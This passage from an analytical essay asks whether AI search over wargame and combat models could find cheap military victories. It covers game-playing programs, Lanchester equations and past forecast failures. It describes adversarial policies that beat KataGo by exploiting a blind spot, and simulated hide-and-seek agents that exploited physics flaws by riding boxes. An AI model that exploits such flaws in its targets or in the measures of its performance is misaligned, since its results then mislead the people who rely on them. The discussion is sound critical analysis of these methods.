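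Traveller's fleet designers knew the rules exactly, and most of the contest was decided before the first shot. Later programs had to make decisions during play without knowing what the opponent held. According to Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, the poker program Libratus bet up to twenty times the pot. Its professional opponents found situations that it handled badly, but its developers could run extra calculations on those situations overnight because the match stopped every evening.

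Computer strategy games add speed and scale. A player of StarCraft II has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at any moment and sees only part of the map. A professional who faced AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, said it used strategies he hadn't thought of. But AI players in these games rely heavily on controlling small units, and when their speed isn't limited, they can dodge enemy fire almost perfectly. Some of their wins therefore show quick, precise control more than good strategy. Both would be useful in a war, but only strategy is relevant to whether a search can find a winning campaign plan.

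OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2 won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games online. Scharre points out that this record made the program look more robust than it was. When OpenAI let an audience choose the program's characters for one match, the audience picked a poor team, and the program kept using its usual tactics, which didn't suit those characters. Each time the game's developer added characters or changed the map, OpenAI's engineers had to rework the program or train a new one. A military program would face the same problem whenever an opponent fielded a new weapon.

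Meta's program Cicero beat human players at Diplomacy, a board game that tests negotiation through alliances among seven powers. Gabriele Farina, who helped to build Cicero, told MIT News that the program wouldn't join an alliance against its own interests, and that it judged whether a player was lying by checking whether the promised move would go against that player's incentives. This rule is reasonable for a board game with a known scoring system, but in a real crisis, working out what the other government wants is often the hardest part. Scharre says that programs for games like Diplomacy have to train on records of human play, because programs that learn only from playing themselves develop habits that human partners don't share.

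Stratego is closer to a battlefield because each player arranges their pieces in secret, and the opponent has to work out from their movements which are strong, which are bluffs and where the flag is. The game has about 10⁵³⁵ possible states. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a program that learned the game from scratch and reached human expert level. DeepNash ranked third among players on Gravon, an online Stratego site, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

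A newer program, Ataraxos, has since played well above that level. In a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that its strategy stayed fixed throughout, so he could spend the series looking for weaknesses. Another former champion, Vincent de Boer, considered this a large handicap for the program. The handicap would matter less if the strategy was near an equilibrium. The score shows that one outstanding player couldn't find a reliable weakness in 20 games, but a machine could search for one over millions of games.

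*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for Generals.io, an online game in which armies spread across a partly hidden map. The program topped the public rankings in all ten weeks of a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

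Training for Generals.io took seven days on four graphics processors, which a small university group can afford. It needed so little computing partly because the game is simple enough for one processor to simulate over 40 million frames a second. A detailed simulation of air and naval combat runs far more slowly.

Even "superhuman" play can leave a lot to chance. The program lost about 26 per cent of its games against one champion and 36 per cent against the other. Being the best player in the world at a fair game doesn't produce a plan that wins 95 per cent of the time. A government that wanted those odds would have to get them mostly from favourable starting conditions.

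### Beating a superhuman program with bad moves

Those records come from games against people and other standard opponents. An opponent trained specifically to beat one program can do much better. The clearest case is Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture groups of stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained another program to defeat it. The attacking program could send positions to KataGo's neural network and receive its responses, but had no access to the network's internal settings. It learned only from its own moves, so training didn't push it to copy KataGo's style or to become good at Go in general.

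The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with about 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without tree search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second attack. This attack lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, and KataGo failed to detect that the whole ring was about to be captured. It won more than 97 per cent of games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman, and 72 per cent when KataGo's search made 10 million position visits per move.

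The programs that beat KataGo still lost to human amateurs. They won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo's play that most people don't have. The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs that they had never trained against, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

A program that beats every human may still have a weakness that a search using little computing power can find, so a strong record against people is weak evidence of how the program would do in the worst case. If an invasion plan wins 97 per cent of the time against the strongest AI defender available, war planners can't tell from the win rate alone whether the plan is excellent or relies, like the ring attack, on a blunder that only this defender makes.

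In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether three defences could close the gap. The first added positions from the ring attack to KataGo's practice games. The second ran for nine rounds, and in each round an attacker found a weakness and KataGo trained to fix it. The third was a Go program built on a different type of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness.

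| Defence | Against the attacks used in training | Against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost 91% of games to one attacker; a later version, with much more search, lost 56% to another |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Lost only a few per cent of games | Lost 81% to one attacker; with much more search, lost 42% to another |
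| Different neural network | Not trained on the attack | Still lost to ring attacks |

Some of these new attackers took little computing power to train. The one that won 81 per cent of its games used less than 5 per cent of what had gone into the defended program. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which amateurs can easily learn to stop. The repairs helped a bit. More search made the defended program harder to beat and increased the computing power needed to train an attacker.

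Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be an easy setting in which to build a robust program. Each turn allows a limited set of moves, the rules never change, and existing programs are far stronger than people. A war gives an opponent many more ways to do something unexpected. But the attackers in these studies could query a frozen copy of their target as often as they liked, and an enemy usually can't do that with a military's planning system. The enemy might steal a copy, or train against a similar commercial product and hope that the weakness carries over, as it did between Go programs.

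Even very simple games can expose this kind of gap. Nim, a children's matchstick game, has an exactly known winning strategy, so researchers can compare a program's every move with the correct one, which they can't do in a wargame. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) concludes from tests on Nim that learning patterns isn't enough to master such games, and that programs may also need more abstract ways of representing them.

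### Military simulators and the Mindgame tournament

In one of the US military's best-known AI victories, an AI pilot beat an experienced human pilot in a simulated dogfight at a DARPA contest in 2020. The AI pilot came from Heron Systems, which also took part in DARPA's Gamebreaker programme. It often fired while the two aircraft were flying head-on towards each other. Scharre explains that human pilots may not practise this shot because of the risk of collision. The program may have found a tactic that people had been too cautious to develop, although a crash in the simulation would only have lost it the game. The contest also tested control of a single aircraft rather than a campaign plan.

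Planning larger battles has usually involved more human help. NTSA's *Marine Wargames Blending AI with Human Thinking* (2023) describes a Marine Corps wargaming project in which people still gave the AI its initial strategy. The developers also removed search shortcuts that work in ordinary games but would, in one participant's words, "never work in real warfare".

The Marine Corps is now running a more direct test. Its Mindgame tournament pits people against an AI in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*). It runs online from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 and uses Command Professional Edition, the professional version of the air and naval combat game that Northrop Grumman used in Gamebreaker. Serving and reserve members of the US military, government civilians and defence contractors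 could apply.

Tuomas Sandholm, who worked on Libratus and the Fog of War chess program, also founded Strategy Robot, the company that built the AI. According to the Marine Corps announcement, the AI uses computational game theory to generate, evaluate and adapt courses of action during play, rather than following a script. After a game, human players can discuss it with a language model that uses the game data to point out their strengths and weaknesses.

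The Marine Corps had published no results by 5 December, four days into the tournament. The number of wins will be the least informative part of the results. If the AI wins a carrier battle 80 per cent of the time, the scenario may favour the side with the carriers, so each scenario needs to be played from both sides. Interpreting the results will also depend on how skilled the volunteers are and whether they can play repeatedly and compare notes. Four months might be long enough for someone to find a weakness in the AI like the one the ring attack exploited. If the AI still wins consistently, it will have shown only that it can beat those volunteers in Command's version of naval war.

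### What current programmes have measured

The US Air Force wants AI players for much larger games. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey 2026) reports that in November 2025 the service's planning office asked companies for AI agents to represent "every entity" in a wargame and respond to events on their own. The agents could play each other, play against people or join human teams. One attraction is that the enemy side would improve too. The article also reports that Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the tools for exploring American plans would work equally well for the opposing side, and that the service intends to use them for both.

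Niewood said that the fog of war, even on the American side, is "not something we really know how to incorporate". He suggested that AI might help if developers can build realistic personas of commanders and operators. For China, there is little recent evidence to build them from, because it hasn't fought a major regional war in decades. Success at Stratego or Fog of War chess leaves much of this problem unsolved, because the rules of those games specify exactly what each player can't see, and a program can consider every possibility that fits. Real commanders receive false reports, misread true ones and don't know which kinds of information they lack.

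Other American programmes are mainly about producing and comparing plans.

| Programme | Purpose | What public accounts measure |
|---|---|---|
| DASH, US Air Force | Help battle managers choose a response to a fast-moving problem | Speed, and whether the plans were workable |
| SCEPTER, DARPA | Generate plans by searching fast simulations, then test them in more detailed ones | Aims, with no published win rate |
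| GenWar, Johns Hopkins APL | Let AI and human players test moves in physics-based simulations | Expected number of games |
| Thunderforge, Pentagon and Scale AI | Help regional commands plan and wargame operations | Aims, with no published win rate |

The DASH experiments in 2025 come closest to a controlled comparison between software and human teams. The software proposed courses of action in seconds, while the teams took minutes, though an Air Force general said that some of the software's early proposals weren't viable. Speed and workability are useful to measure, and they might matter more than anything else to a staff in a crisis, but an opponent can still defeat a plan that the forces are able to carry out.

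Staff at the US Army War College use language models to write detailed wargame scenarios so that students get more practice at building campaigns, according to the college's online journal, War Room (2026). A visiting journalist wrote in 1914 that the college's officers did not play "to see who will win", and that is still true of much military gaming. A scenario that is good for students may be useless for testing whether a plan would work.

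In 2017, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced that their program had beaten leading human players, like the ones Mindgame is looking for, at a national wargaming contest. In 2024, researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University described a virtual commander that takes the top role in large computer wargames. Its performance is harder to judge because the public description covers how it makes decisions in simulations but gives no comparable record against strong opponents.

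No public result, American or Chinese, shows an AI search finding a plan that a military then used to win a real campaign. Secrecy weakens this evidence, since a government with such a plan would have good reason to hide it before the war and perhaps afterwards. Even if a victory were publicised, the AI's share of the credit would be hard to judge, because commanders would have altered the plan, the enemy would have made mistakes, and nobody could replay the campaign with a plan written by human officers. Lenat could at least estimate Eurisko's share, because he had watched the program work every day and knew what he had changed.

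## Can the combat models be trusted?

Eurisko could test its fleets under the same rules as the Traveller tournaments. Real war has no rulebook for a program to copy, so planners need to know how closely their combat models match real fighting.

### One equation and one wrong number

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, devised the best-known combat model during the First World War, with aerial combat in mind. It assumes that every unit on both sides can aim and fire at the enemy throughout the battle. In the notation of MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, R and G are the numbers of red and green units still fighting, and r and g are the numbers of enemy units that each red or green unit destroys per unit of time. Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

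dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Dividing one equation by the other eliminates time and leaves rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives

rR² − gG² = constant.

If this quantity starts positive, it stays positive, so only green can fall to zero and red wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why this is called the "square law". Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and has more units to absorb the enemy's.

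Suppose red attacks with 100 units, green defends with 70, and the units are equally effective. Then 100² − 70² = 5,100, and red has √5,100, or about 71, units left when the last green unit is destroyed. Red has lost 29 units to destroy 70, which a government might consider a victory with few losses. If each green unit is in fact twice as effective as a red one, the difference becomes 100² − 2 × 70² = 200, and only about 14 red units survive. The sides break even when each green unit is 100²/70², or about 2.04, times as effective as a red one. At 2.1 times, red loses all its units and green keeps about 12.

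An error in one input, the enemy's effectiveness, can turn a predicted victory with few losses into a defeat. Effectiveness covers training, morale, equipment and supply. When the two sides are almost evenly matched, a 5 per cent error is enough to change which side the model predicts will win, and no military staff can measure an enemy that precisely before the fighting starts.

The equation itself may also be wrong. When artillery directs unaimed fire into an area, a side's strength grows in proportion to its numbers, not to their square. MacKay also describes a general version, in which analysts fit the exponent to battle data. One analysis of a range of battles implies an exponent of about 0.7. Changing the exponent gives very different results for the same 100 and 70 units, assuming for unaimed fire that both sides spread out over equal areas.

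| How strength grows with numbers | If units are equally effective | If green units are twice as effective | Green's break-even advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (aimed fire) | Red wins with 71 left | Red wins with 14 left | 2.04 |
| In proportion (unaimed fire) | Red wins with 30 left | Green wins with 20 left | 1.43 |
| Power of 0.7 (fitted to past battles) | Red wins with 12 left | Green wins with 16 left | 1.28 |

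Two analysts could agree on every fact about the forces and still disagree about the winner.

Tactics can change the result just as much. The square law assumes that all units fight in one continuous battle. If green has 70 units, each as effective as one of red's 100, and can catch red in two groups of 50 and fight them one at a time, red still wins but has only 10 units left. If red arrives in three equal groups, green wins and keeps about 40 units.

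Past battles don't settle which equation to use. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Lanchester's square law fits the 1945 Battle of Iwo Jima with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Two rival laws also scored above 0.9, so the good fit is weak evidence for any one of them. None of the basic laws fits the daily casualties from Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943, where each side's effectiveness seemed to change over time. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) describes Lanchester's model as widely used in combat simulation research, but notes that simulations of particular battles have diverged from the historical record.

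Even for Iwo Jima, analysts fitted the model after the battle, when they could choose the effectiveness figures that matched the casualties. A planner needs those figures beforehand. MacKay notes that the best-fitting powers vary enormously between battles and concludes that this type of model is of little use for predicting a particular battle.

One historical pattern contradicts the square law more directly. According to *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel*, attackers' casualties have tended to rise in proportion to the ratio of attackers to defenders raised to the power 0.685. Doubling the attackers would then increase their losses by about 60 per cent, whereas under the square law it would cut red's losses from 29 to 13. The pattern doesn't prove that extra attackers cause extra losses, because commanders may send more troops to the battles they expect to be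 hardest.

### Reinforcements that lose the battle

Larger simulations add terrain, supply and commanders' decisions. The decisions cause a further problem, because they can make a side do worse when it attacks with more units. Suppose green has a reserve of 40 units, and a scripted rule sends it to the battle at once if red starts with more than one and a half times green's numbers. When red attacks 70 green units with 100, the ratio is 1.43, so the reserve stays put and, under the square law, red wins with 71 units left. When red attacks with 110, the ratio is 1.57, so the reserve joins in, 110 units meet 110, and both sides are wiped out.

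Some combat models are non-monotonic, meaning that adding capability to one side can make its result worse. In *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) found that this behaviour could be widespread in a simple model where reinforcement decisions depend on the state of the battle. They linked it to mathematical chaos, in which tiny changes at the start can lead to very different endings, and showed that larger, more complex models can have the same problem. Analysts working on the Pentagon's 1997 defence review saw the same behaviour in the model they were using. *Convergence, oscillations, and chaos in a discrete model of combat* (2002) shows that a rule for when the defender withdraws can also produce chaos.

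Some of this may be realistic, because a real defender might well send reserves to meet a bigger attack, though not at a fixed trigger of 1.5. As with the three-to-one rule, a search would exploit the trigger, here by sending exactly 105 units, the largest force that doesn't make the reserve move. An analyst could make the trigger less exact by adding randomness, but *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* (Lucas, 1997) shows that the results can depend heavily on where and how much randomness is added.

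### A base of sand

In the same year, RAND published a broader criticism, *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991), which called the US Defense Department's way of developing and using combat models "fatally flawed". Davis and Blumenthal were insiders, and their paper grew out of a workshop of scientists who had built and used such models. Their main complaint was that the department cared about faster computers and better networks but spent little on finding out whether the models resembled combat. An organisation might accept a new model because it ran faster than the old one and gave the same answers.

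Several flaws in past combat models would mislead an automated search. Some large wargames gave each hexagon on the map the average features of its terrain, so officers wrongly concluded that certain regions were impenetrable. Others limited the speed of Soviet attacks to what Western officers thought reasonable, although Soviet planners aimed to move faster. Ground-combat simulations typically calculated attrition in detail but reduced tactics and command to stereotypes. An officer who knows the region might doubt such results, but an automated search relies entirely on the model, so its plan would leave the supposedly impenetrable regions unguarded and bring up reserves just in time to meet an artificially slow attack.

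Adding detail to a combat model doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. Davis and Blumenthal observed that funders preferred detailed weapon-by-weapon calculations, which multiply the number of uncertain inputs and often produced attrition rates far higher than any in history. Different studies also disagreed widely. When policymakers asked in 1989 how far NATO could safely cut its forces, estimates of the minimum ranged from 15 to 45 divisions.

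These complaints date back to at least 1975, when John Stockfish called in a RAND study for a major shift of talent from building models to empirical research. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) quotes that study. The institute, which studies historical combat data, wrote in 2016 that many of the questions raised in 1991 remained unaddressed.

Davis and Blumenthal also warned against using models as black boxes. A small team that knows a model's limits can work around them, but the risk of serious error grows when the users had no part in building the model. Officers who receive a finished plan from an AI search are likely to have this problem with both the model and the search, since they may understand neither.

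### The Gulf War of 1991

Davis and Blumenthal last revised their paper in February 1991, while the United States was at war with Iraq. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects the main predictions of American casualties in that war.

| Forecaster | Method | Predicted US deaths |
|---|---|---|
| US Central Command medical staff | Not stated | 7,000, among 20,000 casualties |
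| Joshua Epstein | Combat model | 1,049 to 4,136 |
| Barry Posen | Casualty rates from earlier wars | 1,000 in the lower estimate |
| John Mearsheimer | Qualitative comparison of the two armies | Fewer than 1,000 |

The US-led Coalition lost about 240 dead out of 795,000 troops in the 1991 Gulf War. Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) reports that even the best published forecast of its deaths was three times too high, and that some official forecasts were reportedly more than 200 times too high.

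Some of the early forecasts probably assumed a frontal attack by a smaller force, a plan the commanders later abandoned. But in mid-February the US Army's personnel command still expected 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat. Mearsheimer, who used no quantitative model, came closest because he recognised how much better the Coalition's forces were. Some forecast had to come closest, so his success doesn't prove that his method is better in general.

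Biddle argues that the Coalition's technology and skill made Iraqi mistakes much deadlier. Iraq still had at least 600 tanks whose crews fought back, so the Coalition should have lost far more vehicles by historical standards. But the Iraqis piled loose sand around their tanks, which marked their positions in the flat desert and barely slowed a shell. Their outposts also failed to warn the main force that a ground attack was coming. American crews could see the tanks through a sandstorm with thermal sights, and were skilled enough to exploit the mistakes.

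Biddle tested this explanation with a detailed computer reconstruction of the Battle of 73 Easting. He could rerun the simulation with different technology or different mistakes.

| Change to the simulated battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqi tanks properly dug in | 5 |
| Iraqi outposts give warning | About 2 |
| Tanks dug in and outposts give warning | Almost 50 |
| US tanks lack thermal sights | 16 |
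| US units attack in a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

Correcting either Iraqi mistake alone made little difference, but correcting both led to the loss of more than 70 per cent of the American vehicles. An analyst who tested the model's sensitivity by changing one assumption at a time could have concluded that neither mistake mattered much. An attacker who relied on that conclusion would have badly underestimated the losses a competent enemy could inflict.

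This evidence also comes from a simulation, so the usual doubts apply, but Biddle has evidence from outside the simulation. US Marines fought in 1960s tanks without thermal sights but lost few of them. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, a skilled opposing force with simulated Soviet-designed tanks almost always beats visiting American units with modern ones. Neither fact fits the view that technology alone won the war.

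Forecasts for the 1991 Gulf War were too pessimistic. The models failed to show that the coalition could win with few losses.

### Ukraine in 2022 and 2023

Many forecasts before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the opposite mistake. Kyiv didn't fall, but General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, had told members of Congress that it could fall within 72 hours, according to Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours*. The Bulwark's *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?* quotes an article by scholars at CSIS, a Washington think tank, predicting that Russian forces would overrun the city "in a matter of hours".

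Analysts disagree about how widely experts overestimated Russia's military before the invasion of Ukraine. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a report written with Eliot Cohen, O'Brien describes leading experts as wildly wrong and remarkably certain. Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, argues that many specialists had warned against exaggerating Russia's strength and that they were far from agreeing that Russia would win quickly. Renz attributes much of the exaggeration to policymakers and pundits. Renz also doubts that better analysis would make such forecasts reliable, because morale and leadership are hard to measure and their effects vary from war to war.

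Most of these forecasts were expert judgements, not combat model outputs, but RAND had also spent eight years wargaming a Russian attack on the Baltic states. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) compares those games with the real invasion. RAND had assumed that Moscow would prepare seriously for a war against NATO. In Ukraine, Russian leaders expected resistance to collapse quickly, and their forces didn't follow their own planning principles. Supply problems appeared almost immediately, and the troops were less well trained and equipped than the players had expected.

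Gentile and colleagues advise against assuming that Russia would repeat these mistakes. That is sensible for a defender, but an attacker has to worry about the same mistakes in its own army. Even a planning staff's data on its own forces, which it would normally treat as the most reliable part of a model, can be wrong. CNAS (2022), another Washington think tank, lists corruption and falsified reports among the themes in specialists' discussions of why they had misjudged the Russian army. If units lie about their readiness, a search will build its plans on brigades that are much weaker than reported.

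Ukraine's summer 2023 counteroffensive also fell short despite careful wargaming. Ukrainian, American and British officers held eight major tabletop wargames to prepare for it, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *US and the West insisted on Ukraine's targeted counteroffensive* (2023). Ukraine's commanders expected to reach the Sea of Azov in two or three months, but dense minefields and artillery forced them to abandon the original plan on the fourth day. Euromaidan Press' *Why Ukraine's counteroffensive failed* (2023) puts the gain after 100 days at 20 kilometres.

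American and Ukrainian officials give very different reasons for the failure. If Ukraine did not follow the plan used in the wargames, the outcome is a poor test of the games. It is better evidence of how far to trust plans, because experienced officers went through eight rounds of preparation and still produced a timetable that failed within days.

Writers often cite the forecasts for the wars of 1991, 2022 and 2023 because they were badly wrong, so these cases can't show how often forecasts fail. Some of the forecasts were too optimistic and others too pessimistic, so a planner can't correct a model by making every prediction a bit more pessimistic.

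### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

When a combat model scores thousands of plans, the plan with the highest score is likely to be one that the model overrates.

Suppose a program scores 10,000 plans, each with a true chance of success of 0.50, and the scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of 10,000 such errors averages about 3.85 standard deviations, so the top-scoring plan will appear to have a chance of about 0.88, even though it is no better than the others. This apparent chance rises with the number of plans scored, from about 0.75 with 100 plans to about 0.99 with a million.

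If the errors come from running each plan only 25 times, more runs will fix them. With 10,000 runs per plan, the typical error falls to 0.005, and the best plan scores about 0.52. More runs don't reduce model error. One plan may depend on a road that is narrower than the map shows, and another on an enemy unit that is stronger than reported. If all the errors came from the model, the winner would still score 0.88 after a million runs, with a margin of error below a tenth of a percentage point. A staff could easily take that small margin to mean the score is accurate.

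Real plans do differ in quality, so searching has some value. Suppose the true chances vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the errors are as before. The best-looking of 10,000 plans would then appear to have a chance of about 0.93, but its true chance would average about 0.59, so only about 9 of the 43 percentage points of apparent gain would be real. An analyst who knew the spread of both the true chances and the model errors could correct the score. For war plans, nobody knows the spread of the errors, because armies carry out so few of the plans they consider.

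Searching for the opponent's replies lowers the score instead. Suppose all 10,000 plans truly have a 0.50 chance of success against every reply, and the program tests each plan against 100 replies and keeps its worst result. If every pairing has its own error of 0.10, the best plan will appear to have only about a 0.37 chance. This is another reason to let the opponent improve too, but it helps only when the errors differ from reply to reply. If the map shows a ford that doesn't exist, a plan that uses it will score too high against all 100 replies.

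### Riding a box across the floor

These calculations assume that errors are accidental and that selection happens to pick them out. A search that improves its plans step by step can do worse, because each round can move the plans closer to a flaw and make them depend on it more.

A well-known example comes from 2019, when OpenAI researchers trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and walls. The seekers learned to push ramps against the shelters and climb in, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent push a box while standing on it, which the designers hadn't expected any agent to do. In another case, hiders exploited the collision physics to push the ramps out of the playing area.

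Because both sides were improving, the hiders eventually countered the box-riding by locking every box before the seekers arrived. But this was a defense against a move that only the simulation's faulty physics allowed. Neither side was rewarded for making the simulation realistic, so self-play improved their strategies without correcting the physics.

Box-riding is easy to spot on a screen, but a plan that exploits a flaw in a combat model can look like good generalship. Suppose a simulation refuels armoured units instantly whenever they reach a friendly depot. The search might return a plan to advance from depot to depot faster than the enemy can react, and an officer reading it would think it bold and attentive to supply. To catch the error, the officer would have to ask how long refuelling takes in the simulation.

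### Can a model rank plans without predicting the outcome?

Few modellers claim to predict exactly how a battle will end. According to *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), a journal version of the RAND work, many argue instead that their models can show which of two options is better. Davis and Blumenthal similarly recommended using models for exploration rather than as "answer machines".

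A model can rank plans correctly despite large errors. If it overrates every plan by 20 percentage points, the best plan still comes first. Even with independent errors of 0.10, it will correctly prefer a plan with a true chance of success of 0.60 to one with 0.50 about 76 per cent of the time. But finding the best plan among thousands is much harder. If one plan has a true chance of 0.60 and the other 9,999 have 0.50, the model will rank the better plan first in fewer than one in a hundred searches. So models may rank plans well enough for a staff comparing two, but not for an AI comparing thousands.

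Rankings also fail when a model leaves out something that matters more for one option than for another. Davis and Blumenthal describe a long dispute among officers and analysts over whether the A-10, an American ground-attack aircraft, should be the first aircraft cut from the force or the last. Large simulations couldn't settle it, because most of them left out known effects of air power, and different models left out different ones. Similarly, light infantry divisions always did badly in methods that reduced each division to a score, although more detailed analysis of terrain could show that they were good value for certain missions.

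Non-monotonic models can get even simple rankings wrong. According to the journal version, a model can rank options reliably only if extra combat power never makes a side's result worse. In the example with green's reserve, the model ranks an attack with 100 units above an attack with 110. That ranking is right only if the real enemy would react at the same point as green does in the model.

The Gulf War gives the ranking defence only weak support. Fear of heavy casualties in a frontal attack helped persuade the Bush administration to approve a flanking attack with more troops, and casualties were very low. The forecasts were far too high, but they may still have favoured the better plan. In Biddle's account, however, the Marines attacked frontally without suffering heavily, and the main battles against Iraq's Republican Guard were also frontal assaults on prepared positions. The low casualties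 therefore don't prove that the ranking was right.

Finding weaknesses requires less accuracy from a model. If a simulated attack succeeds because two radars depend on the same power line, the defender can send an engineer to check the line. The finding may be useful even if the simulation's casualty figures are nonsense, and a false alarm wastes only some of the engineer's time. A search that finds no weakness is less reassuring, because the wargames with "impenetrable" hexagons could never have shown an attack through those regions.

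An attacker could start from the same discovery about the power line, but would need much more of the model to be right. The defender's repair crews must be slow, its other sensors must miss the attack, and the attacker's aircraft must arrive on time. The opening this creates must also lead to the political result the attacker wants. Inspecting the power line can't confirm any of these things.

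## In which conflicts could a cheap, decisive victory exist to be found?

A program can't find a cheap victory where none exists, however many plans it tests. In the north-south game, the attacker's guaranteed chance of success can't rise above 0.55 unless the game changes. In a real war, four advantages might raise that chance enough to make a cheap victory possible: a large gap in forces, a weakness that the other side hasn't noticed, the ability to plan further ahead than the opponent, and a first strike that destroys the opponent's nuclear weapons.

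### A large gap in forces

When two sides are closely matched, a small error in a combat model can change the predicted winner. A large gap in forces makes this much less likely. Suppose red again attacks with 100 units, but green defends with 30 instead of 70. Red wins under all three versions of Lanchester's model, even if each green unit is twice as effective as a red one.

| How strength grows with numbers | Red units left if units are equally effective | Red units left if green's are twice as effective | Green's break-even advantage |
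|---|---|---|---|
| Square (aimed fire) | 95 | 91 | 11.1 |
| In proportion (unaimed fire) | 70 | 40 | 3.3 |
| Power of 0.7 (fitted to past battles) | 45 | 6 | 2.3 |

Red's losses are much harder to predict than its victory, so a staff that correctly expects to win could still be badly wrong about how many units it would lose. With equally effective units, red loses 5 units under the square law and 55 under the equation fitted to past battles.

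Armies do sometimes defeat much weaker ones quickly and with few losses. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) recounts how the 1991 ground offensive against Iraq led to a ceasefire within 100 hours. The political scientist Alex Weisiger draws a similar lesson from the 2003 war, that an army unprepared for modern battle shouldn't fight a conventional war against an elite one. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger expects AGI, meaning AI that could match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking, to widen the gap between militaries that use AI well and those that don't, but to bring smaller gains against an advanced military that lacks AGI. In Ukraine, both sides have answered each other's drones with jamming and even netting. Weapons also don't last long under heavy fire, so a military's use of even a brilliant AI is limited by how fast its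 factories can replace what it loses.

Governments rarely need a machine to notice a gap this large. A search might find an easier way to exploit it, but the hardest part often comes after the battle. Weisiger points out that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq.

A large gap in military power also doesn't reliably win concessions without a war. In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), a set of letters to a security journal, Jeffrey Lantis argues that overwhelming nuclear superiority gave Washington little leverage over Iraq, Iran or North Korea. An American military study found that before the 2003 war Saddam Hussein was "very confident" that the United States wouldn't dare to attack and would lose if it did.

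### A weakness nobody has noticed

A state without superior forces might still win quickly by finding a flaw the other side didn't know about, such as a software error in its air-defence network. Automated search suits this problem better than campaign planning, because an attacker with a copy of the software can test whether an attack works. Pruet and colleagues describe "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, and give the rapid improvement of AI in cyber security as an example. An AI that was mediocre at strategy could therefore still give a state a serious military advantage.

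A government can also lose a secret when someone else discovers it independently. Pruet and colleagues recall that British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, a method of secure communication, and kept it private for years before it appeared in the open literature. A capable enough AI could likewise work out a code-breaking method or the physics behind a weapon by itself. If it did so inside a data centre, outsiders might see nothing unusual, and the victim wouldn't know there was anything to fix.

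But finding a flaw in one system is far from enough to win a war. Weisiger considers cyberattack the most plausible area for AI to outperform people by a wide margin, yet notes that no cyberattack has ever disabled an opponent's whole society, even though Russia has had strong reason to try in Ukraine. That record comes mostly from human hackers, so it is weak evidence about what an AI could find. Weisiger's other point depends less on the attacker's skill. Militaries can disconnect critical systems from outside networks, leaving an AI no reliable way to reach them. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, so such systems can be reached, but a war plan would need the attack to work on a particular day.

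An invasion would probably need several cyberattacks to succeed at once. If it depends on disabling five separate systems, and each attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of working, all five will work only 59 per cent of the time. The attacker can't rehearse on the real systems without risking discovery, and a routine software update the week before could remove a flaw the attack relies on. The defender can also search its own software for the same flaws, with full access to the code, and fix what it finds.

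### Planning past the trap

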